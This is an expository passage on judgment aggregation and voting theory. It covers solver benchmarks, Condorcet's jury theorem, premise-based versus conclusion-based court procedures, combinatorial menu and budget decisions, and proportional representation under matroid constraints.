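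The program checks whether an answer belongs to at least one outcome by solving the problem twice, the second time with that answer required. If the optimal value is the same both times, the answer belongs to an outcome.

Conati and colleagues tested their program on 405 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, all without a Condorcet winner. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared it with an earlier general-purpose program based on a different kind of logical solver:

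| Rule | Class | Solved by the new program | Solved by the earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Θ₂ᵖ | 99.8% | 66.4% |
| Ranked-agenda | Σ₂ᵖ | 96.3% | 0% |
| Median (Kemeny) | Θ₂ᵖ | 95.1% | 9.1% |
| Max-num (Slater) | Θ₂ᵖ | 93.3% | 43.7% |
| LexiMax | Δ₂ᵖ | 91.9% | 54.6% |
| Minimal-change | Θ₂ᵖ | 83.5% | 15.8% |
| Reversal scoring | Θ₂ᵖ | 64.4% | 0% |
| Max-set | Σ₂ᵖ | 60.2% | 26.2% |
| Max-Hamming | Θ₂ᵖ | 15.5% | 8.6% |

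The earlier program had an easier task because it only had to find one outcome. The new one solved most of the Kemeny and Slater cases within two seconds. Its success depended little on a rule's theoretical complexity class, since the max-Hamming rule was the hardest in practice and the Young rule the easiest, although both belong to the same class.

The election data may also make some rules look easier to compute than they would be on other agendas. Under the winner constraint, the ranked-agenda rule gives maximin, which requires only a count of pairwise votes. Conati and colleagues state that the max-set rule gives the top cycle under this constraint, but they misidentify the ranked-agenda rule's result as ranked pairs.

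In a second test, 1,000 simulated voters submitted random rankings. For the Kemeny rule, the new method handled up to 80 candidates, or 3,160 yes-or-no questions, while the earlier program handled up to 15, or 105 questions. Random rankings are a demanding test because they tend to produce small majorities and many cycles. For the Young rule, performance depended more on the number of voters. With 25 voters, the new method solved most cases with up to 150 candidates in less than 200 seconds, but with 50 voters it handled only up to 50 candidates. In a longer article, *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, Conati and colleagues (2024) again report that their methods can handle much larger problems than the earlier program for every rule they consider.

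Computers can also search for a misreport that benefits the person making it. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, study how hard it is to decide whether such a misreport exists. For the median rule, Conati and colleagues place this problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, so it can be harder than computing the outcome. They outline a program that picks a false judgment set, checks whether every resulting outcome contains the answers the person wants, and tries another if not. This difficulty protects a group only if the cases the group faces are hard. A court with three judges and three questions has no such protection, since each judge has only four judgment sets to try.

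## Choosing a framework when the inputs are tastes, facts or reasons

A voting rule gives the same outcome for the same ballots whether they record wishes or beliefs. But whether that outcome is good depends on which they record, so a group has to decide what its ballots mean before it can choose a framework.

### Is a preference a judgment?

The preference agenda represents a ranking as a set of beliefs, but a preference seems to be a desire. Someone can prefer tea to coffee without believing that tea is better, and someone who prefers coffee isn't making a mistake.

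Dietrich and List replied by reading each voter's judgment set as what that voter wants the group to prefer. The group's judgment set then describes what the group does prefer.

This reading accounts well for disagreement. If Ann wants the group to prefer tea and Bob wants it to prefer coffee, their wishes conflict but neither person is mistaken. The reading also explains why each voter must submit a ranking. A group preference has to be a ranking, so a voter whose wishes form a cycle wants something impossible. People do sometimes want incompatible things, but Arrow's framework assumes that each voter has resolved such conflicts before submitting a ranking.

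The reply works less well for private tastes. Suppose Ann enjoys opera more than football, but wants the group to choose football because it is Bob's birthday and he likes football more. On Dietrich and List's reading, her ballot puts football first. A group that wants to know what its members enjoy needs her to put opera first. The reply therefore covers what people want the group to choose, which may differ from what they like. It also treats the individual inputs as desires and the group's output as a description, so the rule no longer combines several attitudes into one of the same kind.

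If we reject the reply for these reasons, the embedding is still mathematically valid. The match between rankings and judgment sets, the derivation of Arrow's theorem and the results about voting rules depend only on which answers are permitted, so they would hold even if "yes" meant only "I rank x above y". In their recent work on many-valued issues, Dietrich and List likewise allow the inputs to be degrees of belief, desire or approval. But we would lose the claim that a voter's ranking can be true or false. Any argument that depends on truth, such as the argument that large groups are more accurate than small ones, would then need a separate justification to apply to an election.

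### Three aims

A group may want to satisfy its members' wishes, find the correct answer to a factual question, or reach a decision backed by consistent reasons. Assigning the first aim to preference aggregation and the other two to judgment aggregation gives a poor match.

Linked yes-or-no questions can be about what people want. When a council can fund only two of three projects, for example, there may be no fact about which pair is correct. If the councillors care about each question equally, the median rule still makes sense, because it gives them as many of the answers they want as possible.

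Rankings can be about facts, as when several doctors rank treatments by how many patients each one cures. One order is correct, and the doctors' rankings are evidence about it.

Only the aim of giving reasons clearly favours one framework, judgment aggregation, because a ranking doesn't include reasons for its comparisons. A hiring panel that has to explain why it ranked one applicant above another must add questions about research or teaching, which turns its ranking problem into a larger judgment problem.

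### Votes as evidence

Condorcet's *jury theorem* explains why a group might be better than its members at finding the truth. Suppose an odd number of people answer a yes-or-no question, each has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one person, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

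If p is 0.7, for example, all three members of a group are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With eleven members, this rises to 0.92. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows, and in a large group it is almost certainly wrong.

Condorcet applied the same idea to rankings. He assumed that the alternatives have a correct order and that voters sometimes misperceive it. Young (1988) explains in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet found a statistically correct rule for estimating the most likely order. The rule is now named after Kemeny.

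To see why, suppose each voter orders each pair of alternatives correctly with probability p, again independently and greater than one half, and we keep only ballots that form rankings. If a possible true order agrees with the ballots on A pairwise comparisons and disagrees on D, the probability of those ballots is proportional to pᴬ(1 − p)ᴰ. Since A + D is the same for every order, the ballots are most probable under the order with the most agreement. The Kemeny rule picks that order, so its result is a *maximum likelihood* estimate of the true order.

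In an earlier example, four of ten voters had the ranking abc, three had bca and three had cab. The order abc agrees with 18 of their 30 pairwise comparisons, and bca and cab each agree with 16. If p is 0.6, each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so these ballots are 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely if abc is the true order as if bca is. The majorities form a cycle, but on this interpretation the cycle is only a sign that some voters made mistakes.

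The alternative at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. Young points out that Condorcet's claim for the Condorcet winner is not strictly true, because the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative. In Slavkovik's example, five voters submit the rankings acdb, bcda, dacb, abdc and dacb, which make d the Condorcet winner and a the Borda winner. If all 24 orders were equally likely before the vote and p is 0.6, the most likely order is dacb. But when we add up the probabilities of all the orders that put each alternative on top, a has a 42.2 percent chance of being best, against 41.5 percent for d. When p is above about 0.605, d is more likely than a to be best.

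The Borda count does well when voters are unreliable because the likelihood that an alternative is best is a sum over every possible order of the other alternatives. When p, the probability that a voter compares two alternatives correctly, is close to one half, the votes comparing those others with one another nearly cancel out across the orders. This leaves the alternative's Borda score, which is the total number of votes it receives in its own pairwise contests.

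A later paper with the same title, *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990), adds that axioms also justify Condorcet's procedure. So a group can have a reason to use the Kemeny rule even if it doubts that a true order exists.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Courts and committees face a similar choice between estimating the answers to all the related questions and estimating only one. In the premise-based procedure, the group takes majority votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion from the results. In the *conclusion-based procedure*, it takes a majority vote only on the conclusion.

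Suppose each of three judges has a 0.7 probability of being right on each of two premises, the contract and the breach, and all six answers are independent. The majority on each premise is then right with probability 0.784.

Under the premise-based procedure:

- If both premises are true, the verdict is correct only when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.61.
- If only one is true, the verdict is wrong only when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one. This has probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.17, which leaves 0.83.
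- If neither is true, the verdict is wrong only when both majorities are wrong. This has probability 0.216 × 0.216 = 0.05, which leaves 0.95.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, we first need the probability x that one judge votes for liability. A judge does so only by accepting both premises, so x is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if both are true, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if one is, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither is. At least two of the three judges vote for liability with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, which gives 0.49, 0.11 and 0.02. In the last two situations such a verdict is a mistake, so we subtract from 1:

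| True premises | Premise-based verdict correct | Conclusion-based verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The premise-based procedure is better than the conclusion-based procedure at recognising liability but worse at rejecting it. If each premise independently has an even chance of being true, the two are almost equally accurate, at 80.7 and 80.9 percent respectively. The premise-based procedure becomes more accurate when each premise has more than about a 51 percent chance of being true.

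With three judges, the procedures give different verdicts only when one judge accepts both premises and the other two each accept a different one, as in the contract case. Suppose each premise had an even chance of being true before the vote. Two of the three judges support each premise, so each is now true with probability 0.7. Both are true with probability 0.49, only the contract premise with 0.21, only the breach premise with 0.21, and neither with 0.09. The most likely case is that both are true, which is the premise-based result. But the probability that the defendant is not liable is 0.51. Kemeny and Borda can give different results for the same reason, since the most likely complete description need not contain the most likely answer to one question.

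### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The table counts a verdict as correct even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. For example, if there was a breach but no contract, a judge who finds a contract and no breach still reaches the correct verdict. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) and its shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, separate such lucky verdicts from those reached without mistakes.

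If a decision counts as correct only when it is reached for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure always does better in this model. It requires a correct majority on each premise, whereas the conclusion-based procedure requires a majority of judges who are each right about both premises. With three judges who each have a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise, the probability of a correct decision for the right reasons is 0.61 under the premise-based procedure and 0.49 under the conclusion-based one, whichever premises are true.

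Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is usually better even if correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons count. The conclusion-based procedure does better when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the premises are unlikely to be true. Lucky verdicts are common in these conditions, because a judge who is mistaken about a premise can reach the right verdict only if the defendant is not liable. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that even someone who cares about collective knowledge, and not just true verdicts, might accept the conclusion-based procedure in such cases. Some philosophers hold that knowledge is true belief from a reliable method, and the conclusion-based procedure is the more reliable one here.

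Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the procedures by their error rates. A false positive here is a verdict of liable against a defendant who is not liable, and they measure its probability in the worst case, when exactly one premise is true. For a committee of eleven, they report:

| Competence on each premise | Premise-based: liability recognised | Premise-based: false positives | Conclusion-based: liability recognised | Conclusion-based: false positives |
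|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57% | 19% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 7% | 47% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 1% | 83% | 0.4% |

Alabert and Farré prove that the premise-based procedure is better for every committee size and level of competence if both kinds of error are equally bad. They give the two error rates equal weight, however rarely liable defendants come before the court. Bovens and Rabinowicz found exceptions, but under a different criterion. They weight each situation by how often it arises, so a court that sees few liable defendants benefits more from avoiding false positives.

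A court may also think it worse to hold an innocent defendant liable than to let a liable one go. In Alabert and Farré's comparison, if there are three judges and each has a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise, the conclusion-based procedure becomes better than the premise-based one once a false positive counts more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as a false negative. With eleven judges and a 0.75 chance, the premise-based procedure is the best of the three they study until the ratio reaches about 7. From there to about 55, the best is a compromise that finds liability only if the judges who accept both premises outnumber those who deny there was a contract and outnumber those who deny there was a breach. Above about 55, the conclusion-based procedure is best.

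### Which questions people can answer

People who are fairly good at judging each of two premises may still judge both correctly less than half the time (see the earlier figures on inconsistency). In that case, List (2006) shows in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, if both premises are true, a large group's majorities on the premises are almost certainly right, but its majority on the conclusion is almost certainly wrong. A large university committee of such people that votes directly on tenure would turn down nearly everyone, including candidates excellent in both teaching and research.

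List also describes the reverse case, in which people can judge the conclusion better than the premises. Suppose a panel of climate scientists believes that significant warming will occur if and only if at least one of three causes is operating. If one is, each scientist has a 60 percent chance of predicting warming, but may attribute it to the wrong cause. Say 30 percent name the first cause, 20 percent the second and 10 percent the third. A large panel that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly predict warming. If it votes on the causes, it will reject all three and predict no warming.

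The same problem can make a group too confident. If engineers agree that a space shuttle has a fault but disagree about which part is faulty, a majority may approve each part. A group using the premise-based procedure then concludes that the shuttle is safe.

Neither procedure is therefore better in general at reaching the correct answer. List advises finding out which questions the members answer correctly more than half the time, and voting on those. This is hard to do when no one can check past answers, as often happens in court.

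The independence assumption is also weak, because judges hear the same witnesses and read the same documents, so a convincing forgery may mislead them all. Dietrich and List call the assumptions of the basic jury theorem "very unrealistic" and replace them with the weaker assumption that people only *tend* to be competent. Their competence may fall below one half in some situations, provided it is at least as likely to exceed one half by the same amount. Under majority voting on a yes-or-no question, larger groups are then still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy usually stays below some limit.

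For example, suppose the evidence is sound in 90 percent of cases and misleading in the other 10 percent. Each judge is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. One judge is then right 66 percent of the time, and a panel of three is right 73 percent of the time. No panel, however large, can exceed 90 percent, because a large panel is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

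### Should a group have to give reasons?

Accuracy alone cannot settle the choice, because a group may owe people reasons as well as a verdict. Courts are the clearest case. Slavkovik notes that a court has to justify its verdict with reasons based on the law. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager as admitting that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" when the reasons and the verdict conflict. Kornhauser and Sager's metavote leaves that choice to the judges.

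Pettit extends the demand for reasons to democratic groups generally, and calls this the "collectivization of reason". A bare majority for a policy might reflect only a passing mood. List divides the demand into two parts. A group should be able to defend its actions with reasons it has itself adopted, and its reasons and decisions should be consistent with one another. We expect both of an individual, and Pettit sees no reason to exempt a group that acts in its own name.

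Accountability is another argument for voting on the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that a premise vote puts the group's reasons on public record, where citizens can challenge them. A direct vote on the outcome hides those reasons, so in a tenure decision, for instance, nobody could tell whether the department had ignored teaching or added private criteria. However, members who care only about the outcome can misreport their views on the premises, and then the published reasons are not the real ones.

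The case for voting on outcomes alone draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends "incompletely theorized" agreements, in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on why. Sunstein had judges in mind and favours public deliberation in politics, but List applies the idea to collective decisions of every kind. In List's example, a legislature unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. One third of its members have scientific reasons, another third religious reasons and the rest economic reasons:

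| | Scientific reason | Religious reason | Economic reason | Protect the habitat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | no | no | yes |
| Second third | no | yes | no | yes |
| Last third | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

The premise-based procedure rejects every reason and therefore rejects a policy that everyone supports. In a large group, the two procedures will almost certainly disagree if each member independently accepts each of three possible reasons with the same probability, between 21 and 50 percent.

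An official statement of reasons could also do harm, even if a majority agreed on one. A declaration that the habitat deserves protection as God's creation would alienate atheists who were happy to vote for the policy. On this view, the group gains little by settling a question that doesn't affect what it does. Voting on the outcome alone also avoids the impossibility theorems, because an agenda with a single question has no logical links between questions.

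This argument is much stronger for the legislature than for a court. The habitat is equally safe whatever the legislators' reasons, but a losing party in court is entitled to know which legal claim failed, and later courts may have to follow the reasoning. List finds an intermediate position in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, in which the group's agenda would include political reasons that people with different worldviews could share, but leave metaphysical reasons to individuals.

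A group that agrees to give reasons still has to decide which propositions count as premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the premise-based procedure can give different results depending on how detailed the premises are. Suppose a contract may be written or oral, and a breach may be late delivery or faulty goods. Judge 1 finds a written contract and late delivery, judge 2 finds an oral contract and faulty goods, and judge 3 finds none of these. If the court votes on the four detailed findings, each fails by two to one and the defendant is not liable. If it votes on whether there was a contract of either kind and a breach of either kind, both pass by two to one and the defendant is liable.

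A legal doctrine may specify the right level, but other fields may have no natural starting point. In the example of the three experts who estimated a country's output, Dietrich and List suggest taking output per worker and the number of workers as premises and deducing total output from the middle estimates, which puts the number of workers at 26 million. If the panel instead started from output per worker and total output, it would conclude that there were 27.4 million workers. Both sets of estimates are consistent, and Dietrich and List warn that in a complex system such as an economy there may be no clear criterion for choosing the premises.

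## Choosing a framework by the kind of decision required

A group also has to decide what form its result should take. It may need one winner, a combination of options, or answers to several questions. Slavkovik recommends a framework for each kind of problem:

- Voting or preference aggregation, if the group has to choose one option from a list.
- Judgment aggregation, if it has to answer several linked yes-or-no questions at the same time.
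- *Belief merging*, if it wants to learn what is true from several sources but has no fixed list of questions. This branch of computer science combines sets of statements into one consistent set.

The first recommendation assumes that the options are independent. If choosing one option means choosing or excluding another, Slavkovik again prefers judgment aggregation.

An election for one office is the clearest case for voting. Voters' rankings can be translated into answers on the preference agenda, the set of questions about whether one candidate is better than another, but this adds questions without adding information. The translation is useful for comparing voting rules but isn't needed to run the election.

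Other cases are less clear, because the choice of framework also depends on what people can realistically report and whether anyone can list all the possible outcomes.

### What people can report

Voters may not complete even a short ranking. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron, 2026) uses data from 1,070 Scottish local elections, in which only 13 percent of ballots ranked every candidate.

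In judgment aggregation, people answer simpler questions, but the standard form requires them to answer every one. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, object that people cannot be expected to have an opinion on every issue, so their model allows a third response that supports neither yes nor no.

People may also be unable to give answers that fit the constraint. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) describes friends planning a trip around the world with one stop on each continent. Flight prices and connections change daily, so nobody knows which combinations of cities will be affordable when the group books. It therefore makes sense to let each friend name their favourite cities and to apply the budget only to the group's choice.

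Some questions should not be put to a vote. Slavkovik calls an answer a *controlled judgment* if one person has authority over it, as when only one member of a team knows whether they can perform an action. Suppose that member says the action is feasible, and the team's planner, who has authority over whether a plan will work if the action is feasible, says that it will. If a majority votes that the plan will not work, the three answers are inconsistent. The team could avoid this by treating the first two answers as fixed and deducing the third.

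### When nobody has listed the questions

Belief merging starts from whatever each source reports, and the sources need not discuss the same things. The result only has to be consistent and meet any constraint the user adds. If all the reports are compatible with one another and with the constraint, merging simply combines them.

Judgment aggregation can produce conclusions that no source stated. In Slavkovik's example, a traveller consults reviews and guides about Sicily. Suppose one guide reports that hotels cost less than 50 euros a night, and another that hotels at such prices are affordable. Together they imply that Sicily has affordable hotels. A vote on whether it does would miss this conclusion, because neither guide states an answer to that question.

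The two frameworks overlap. We could make an agenda from every statement in the reports, although most sources would then leave many questions unanswered. Slavkovik recommends judgment aggregation if the user wants only the answers to specific questions, but warns that it can give a different result from merging all the information.

For example, suppose the traveller wants to know whether Sicily has both good beaches and interesting sights, and three guides disagree in the same pattern as the judges in the contract case. One reports only good beaches, one only interesting sights, and one both. If the only question on the agenda is whether Sicily has both, the majority answer is no. One way of merging the guides is to choose the description of Sicily that disagrees with them least about the beaches and the sights. That description includes both, so the merged answer is yes. Judgment aggregation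 can give the same answer if the traveller asks about beaches and sights separately, but the traveller must know in advance that these are the relevant questions.

### A menu with eighteen possible meals

Slavkovik's example of linked options is a banquet. The caterer offers three starters, two main courses and three desserts, and everyone will eat the same meal. Problems in which a group chooses a combination of options are called *voting in combinatorial domains*.

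There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible meals. In an ordinary election, each guest would have to rank all 18, and there are about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings. With judgment aggregation, guests answer only eight questions, one for each dish, under the constraint that the meal contains exactly one dish from each course. A fourth course with three options would increase the number of meals to 54 but the number of questions only to 11.

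However, with this constraint judgment aggregation adds little to ordinary voting. If the guests split evenly among the three starters, a majority rejects each one, which the constraint does not permit. The median rule must still choose a starter, and any choice agrees with that starter's supporters on all three starter questions and with every other guest on one. The rule therefore picks the starter with the most supporters. The same reasoning applies to the other courses, so the result is the same as three separate plurality votes.

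The framework becomes more useful when a constraint links the courses. Suppose one starter is a tart, one dessert is a cheesecake, and the caterer's only oven can't fit both. One extra condition excludes the two meals that contain both dishes. If each is the most popular dish in its course, three separate votes would select an impossible meal, while the median rule selects the permitted meal with the most agreement.

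### When taste in one course depends on another

The eight questions have a serious weakness, because they do not show how a guest's taste in one course depends on another. Suppose three guests all want the same starter but have these preferences about the rest of the meal:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest 1 | risotto, fruit | fish, cheesecake | fish, fruit | risotto, cheesecake |
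| Guest 2 | fish, cheesecake | risotto, fruit | fish, fruit | risotto, cheesecake |
| Guest 3 | risotto, cheesecake | risotto, fruit | fish, cheesecake | fish, fruit |

Guests 1 and 2 think that risotto and cheesecake are too heavy together. If all three guests report only their favourite meal, risotto and cheesecake each win by two votes to one. The caterer can serve both, so every rule that preserves majorities selects this combination. But it is the last choice of guests 1 and 2, so it would lose a direct vote against any of the other three combinations.

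A vote on whole meals would find the Condorcet winner, risotto with fruit. Voting on the main course first and then the dessert would give the same result, because risotto would win the first vote and guests 1 and 2 would then choose fruit. But guest 1 wants risotto only if fruit follows, and would have to vote for it before knowing the dessert.

Another solution is a *conditional ballot*, on which a guest can ask for fruit after risotto and cheesecake after fish. The ballot stays short if each course depends on only one or two others. If every course depends on all the rest, the guest has to describe nearly every possible meal, and the eight questions no longer save any work.

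### A combination that nobody chose

A similar problem can arise in referendums on several questions. Suppose a town votes separately on whether to build a library at each of three sites, and thirteen residents cast these ballots:

| Site 1, site 2, site 3 | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 3 |
| no, yes, no | 3 |
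| no, no, yes | 3 |
| no, no, no | 0 |

When a town votes separately on each proposed library site, every site can lose by seven votes to six, so the town builds no library even though every voter wants at least one. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker named this the *paradox of multiple elections*. The combination that wins the separate votes can be the one the fewest voters chose.

Unlike in the contract case, the result in the paradox breaks no stated rule, so majority-preserving judgment rules select it. That is the right outcome if people care about each question separately, because "no, no, no" matches 21 of the 39 individual answers, more than any other combination, even though nobody voted for it.

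For libraries, the number of answers a plan matches is a poor measure of what the voters want, because one library makes a second less valuable. If the town foresees this, it can require a yes for at least one site. The median rule then gives a tie among the three single-library plans, each of which matches 20 answers. Judgment aggregation can handle the link between the sites only if someone writes it into the constraint.

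### A council with money for two projects

In the five-member council that Endriss describes, the link is a budget that covers any two of three projects. They are refurbishing a school, holding a summer of culture and building a car park:

| | School | Culture | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 2 | no | no | yes |
| Councillor 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Councillor 4 | yes | yes | no |
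| Councillor 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority approves all three projects, so the council has to give one up. The median rule returns a tie between the school with culture and the school with the car park, because each matches 9 of the 15 answers and no other affordable result matches more than 8.

We could instead treat each affordable bundle as a candidate and count the ballots that name it exactly. The school with culture gets two votes, the school with the car park gets one and the car park alone gets one. Plurality chooses the school with culture, but this leaves out councillor 5, whose ballot does not name an affordable bundle.

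Councillors 1 and 4 prefer the school with culture. Councillor 3 prefers the school with the car park, and councillor 2 presumably does too, since that option includes the only project councillor 2 supports. Councillor 5 wants every project, and the ballot does not show which one they would give up first.

By Slavkovik's criteria, judgment aggregation suits this decision because the budget links the three questions. But only seven bundles are affordable, including the one with no projects, so the councillors could rank them instead. The rankings would show how councillor 5 compares the two leading bundles and whether anyone thinks two projects work badly together. With twenty projects, there could be up to 1,048,576 bundles, too many to rank.

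Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro point out that even when there are many projects, a tight budget may leave very few possible combinations, as when an office chooses the features of a shared computer. A group should therefore count the permitted outcomes before deciding that there are too many to list.

### Electing a committee

A committee election fills several seats from one list of candidates. There are 15,504 ways to choose five members from twenty candidates, so voters normally rank or approve individual candidates. Chingoma and colleagues (2022) reproduce several voting rules for such elections by changing the constraint on the group's answers.

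The agenda asks whether each candidate is "at least as good as" each other candidate. For a committee of k members, one version of the constraint places k tied winners above everyone else and leaves the losers not comparable with one another. If voters submit rankings, the median rule elects the k candidates with the highest Borda scores and the max-num rule elects the k with the best Copeland scores, which extends the results for a single winner.

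Approval ballots have the same form. The candidates a voter approves are tied above the rest, and the rest are not comparable, since the voter has expressed no view on their relative merits. With m candidates, there are m questions of the form "is x at least as good as y?" for each candidate x, including one that compares x with itself. The voter answers yes to all m if they approve x and no to all m if they don't. The group's answers are likewise all yes if x wins and all no if x loses. Each approved candidate who wins therefore adds the same amount to the total agreement, so the median rule elects the candidates with the most approvals.

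A shorter agenda would suffice for approval ballots, with one question per candidate ("should x be on the committee?") and the constraint that exactly k answers are yes. The longer agenda is useful because it can also represent rankings.

Electing the most popular candidates can leave a large minority without a representative. Suppose 60 voters approve five candidates from one party, 40 approve five from another, and there are five seats. Approval voting gives all five seats to the first party. *Proportional approval voting*, or PAV, gives a voter's first approved winner a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A three-two split wins with 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 40 × (1 + 1/2) = 170, compared with 165 for four-one and 137 for five-nil. The *Chamberlin–Courant rule* counts only whether each voter has at least one approved winner, so any committee that includes both parties gets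 the maximum score.

These weights reproduce both rules if we apply them to the number of candidates whom the voter approves and the group elects. Chingoma and colleagues state without proof that applying them to the number of agreements also reproduces both rules, but this is false under their definition, which also counts agreement about who should lose. Suppose a, b and c compete for one seat and every voter approves only a. If b wins, the voters still agree with the group about rejecting c. With one seat, both rules give weight only to the first agreement, so electing b scores as much as electing a.

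They also propose a condition for proportional representation in judgment aggregation. Judgment aggregation has no fixed number of seats, so they use the number of yes answers the group gives instead. To allow for logical links, they count only questions whose answers the rest of the agenda can never settle. In the contract case, any two yes answers imply the third, so no question counts and the condition gives no group of judges a claim to representation.

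### Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* applies the budget limit to both the residents' ballots and the result. Rey, Endriss and de Haan, in *Designing Participatory Budgeting Mechanisms Grounded in Judgment Aggregation*, apply the limit only to the result, so residents can support every project they like without adding up the costs.

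The agenda has one question for each project. The constraint permits exactly the bundles of projects that the town has the resources for, and it can cover several resources, such as money and land. It can also include quotas for different types of project and dependencies between projects, such as funding a bicycle shed only if the cycle path is funded. This flexibility is the main reason to use judgment aggregation here, although dependencies can make it hard to compute even one permitted bundle. *A general framework for participatory budgeting with additional constraints* (2025) is a later journal version of this work.

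One difficulty is that these rules treat an unmarked project as a rejected one. Suppose 100 residents vote on three projects of equal cost, and the town can afford two. The projects receive 60, 45 and 40 approvals. Only the first has a majority, and funding it alone fits the budget, so every majority-preserving rule chooses that outcome and leaves half the money unspent. Some of the 55 people who did not mark the second project may not have read about it.

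Rey and colleagues study a condition called *exhaustiveness*, which forbids leaving money unspent when it could pay for another project. A town can add this condition to the constraint, and the median rule would then fund the projects with 60 and 45 approvals. The town may not want this if leaving a project unmarked means opposing it, so it has to decide what a blank answer means before it chooses a rule.

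A town might also treat the votes as evidence about which projects would do the most good. Rey and Endriss (2025) do this in *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives*, where they treat each ballot as an imperfect estimate of the best set of projects.

### Proportional representation under constraints

Researchers have recently studied how to give groups of voters a fair share of a result that must meet constraints. Such constraints are common. Kwacz and colleagues mention gender quotas in the German and Polish Green parties, neighbourhood budget limits in Amsterdam and rules against funding conflicting projects in Katowice.

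*A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) uses one model for committees, budgets, rankings and linked judgments. The group selects items from a list, and a constraint determines which sets it may select. For judgments, the items are the yes and no answers to each question.

Their basic condition determines when a group of voters deserves a certain number of items. Suppose 30 percent of voters all approve the same three candidates for a committee of ten. Other voters might object that electing these three would leave no room for a set of candidates they want. If that set has seven members or fewer, both sets fit on the committee. If it has eight or more, the other voters are asking for at least 8 of 11 places, or 73 percent, although they make up only 70 percent of the electorate. The objection fails in either case, so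 the group deserves three candidates. The condition then requires that at least one member of the group approve three or more of the winners.

Some permitted result always meets this condition, whatever the constraint, but finding it is harder. Masařík and colleagues prove that PAV and another well-known rule, Phragmén's sequential rule, guarantee their proportionality conditions if and only if the constraint is a *matroid*. Permitted sets here include parts of a complete result. In a matroid, whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, we can add some item from the larger set to the smaller one and still have a permitted set.

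| Problem | Smaller set | Larger set | Can we add an item from the larger set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee with two seats | a | b, c | yes |
| Budget of 100 | one project costing 100 | two projects costing 50 each | no |
| Contract case | liable | no contract, not liable | no |
| Ranking | a over b, b over c | c over b, c over a, b over a | no |

Fixed-size committees, independent yes-or-no questions and quotas for groups that don't overlap pass this test for every pair of sets. Rankings, linked judgments and budgets with unequal costs fail it. Committee elections in which people can vote against candidates also fail, as *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) notes.

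Endriss's council passes this test because it can fund any two projects. PAV gives the school and the car park together a score of 6, and the other two pairs 5.5 each. Phragmén's rule reaches the same result by giving voters virtual money at a constant rate. If each project costs one unit and each councillor earns one unit an hour, the school's four supporters can buy it together after fifteen minutes. They then have nothing left, while councillor 2 still has a quarter of a unit. Fifteen minutes later, the car park's supporters have one unit between them and the supporters of culture have three quarters, so the council funds the school and the car park. Every councillor gets at least one project they support. Endriss also suggests breaking the median rule's tie this way, since the other bundle would make councillor 2 "extremely unhappy".

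*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends the virtual-money approach to ballots that give each item a numerical value. Voters can refuse to pay for an item they can afford if a better one will soon be available. The ballots let voters express how strongly they prefer each item, but the approach assumes that the values of separate items add up, so it would not solve the problem of risotto and cheesecake.

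Kwacz and colleagues show why a group using ranked ballots cannot simply make a proportional ranking and then apply the constraint. Suppose a town has to choose between a red and a blue option on each of many questions. Fifty-one percent of voters rank all the red options above all the blue ones, and the rest do the reverse. A proportional ranking alternates between the colours, starting with the red option on the first question, then the blue option on the same question. Choosing the red option rules out the blue one, so if the town goes down the list and takes every option that is still possible, it chooses red on every question, and 49 percent of voters get none of the options they prefer.

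The paper's own rule accounts for the constraint at every step, and it guarantees proportional results exactly when the constraint is a matroid. For ordinary committee elections with approval ballots, the paper recommends older rules such as PAV instead.

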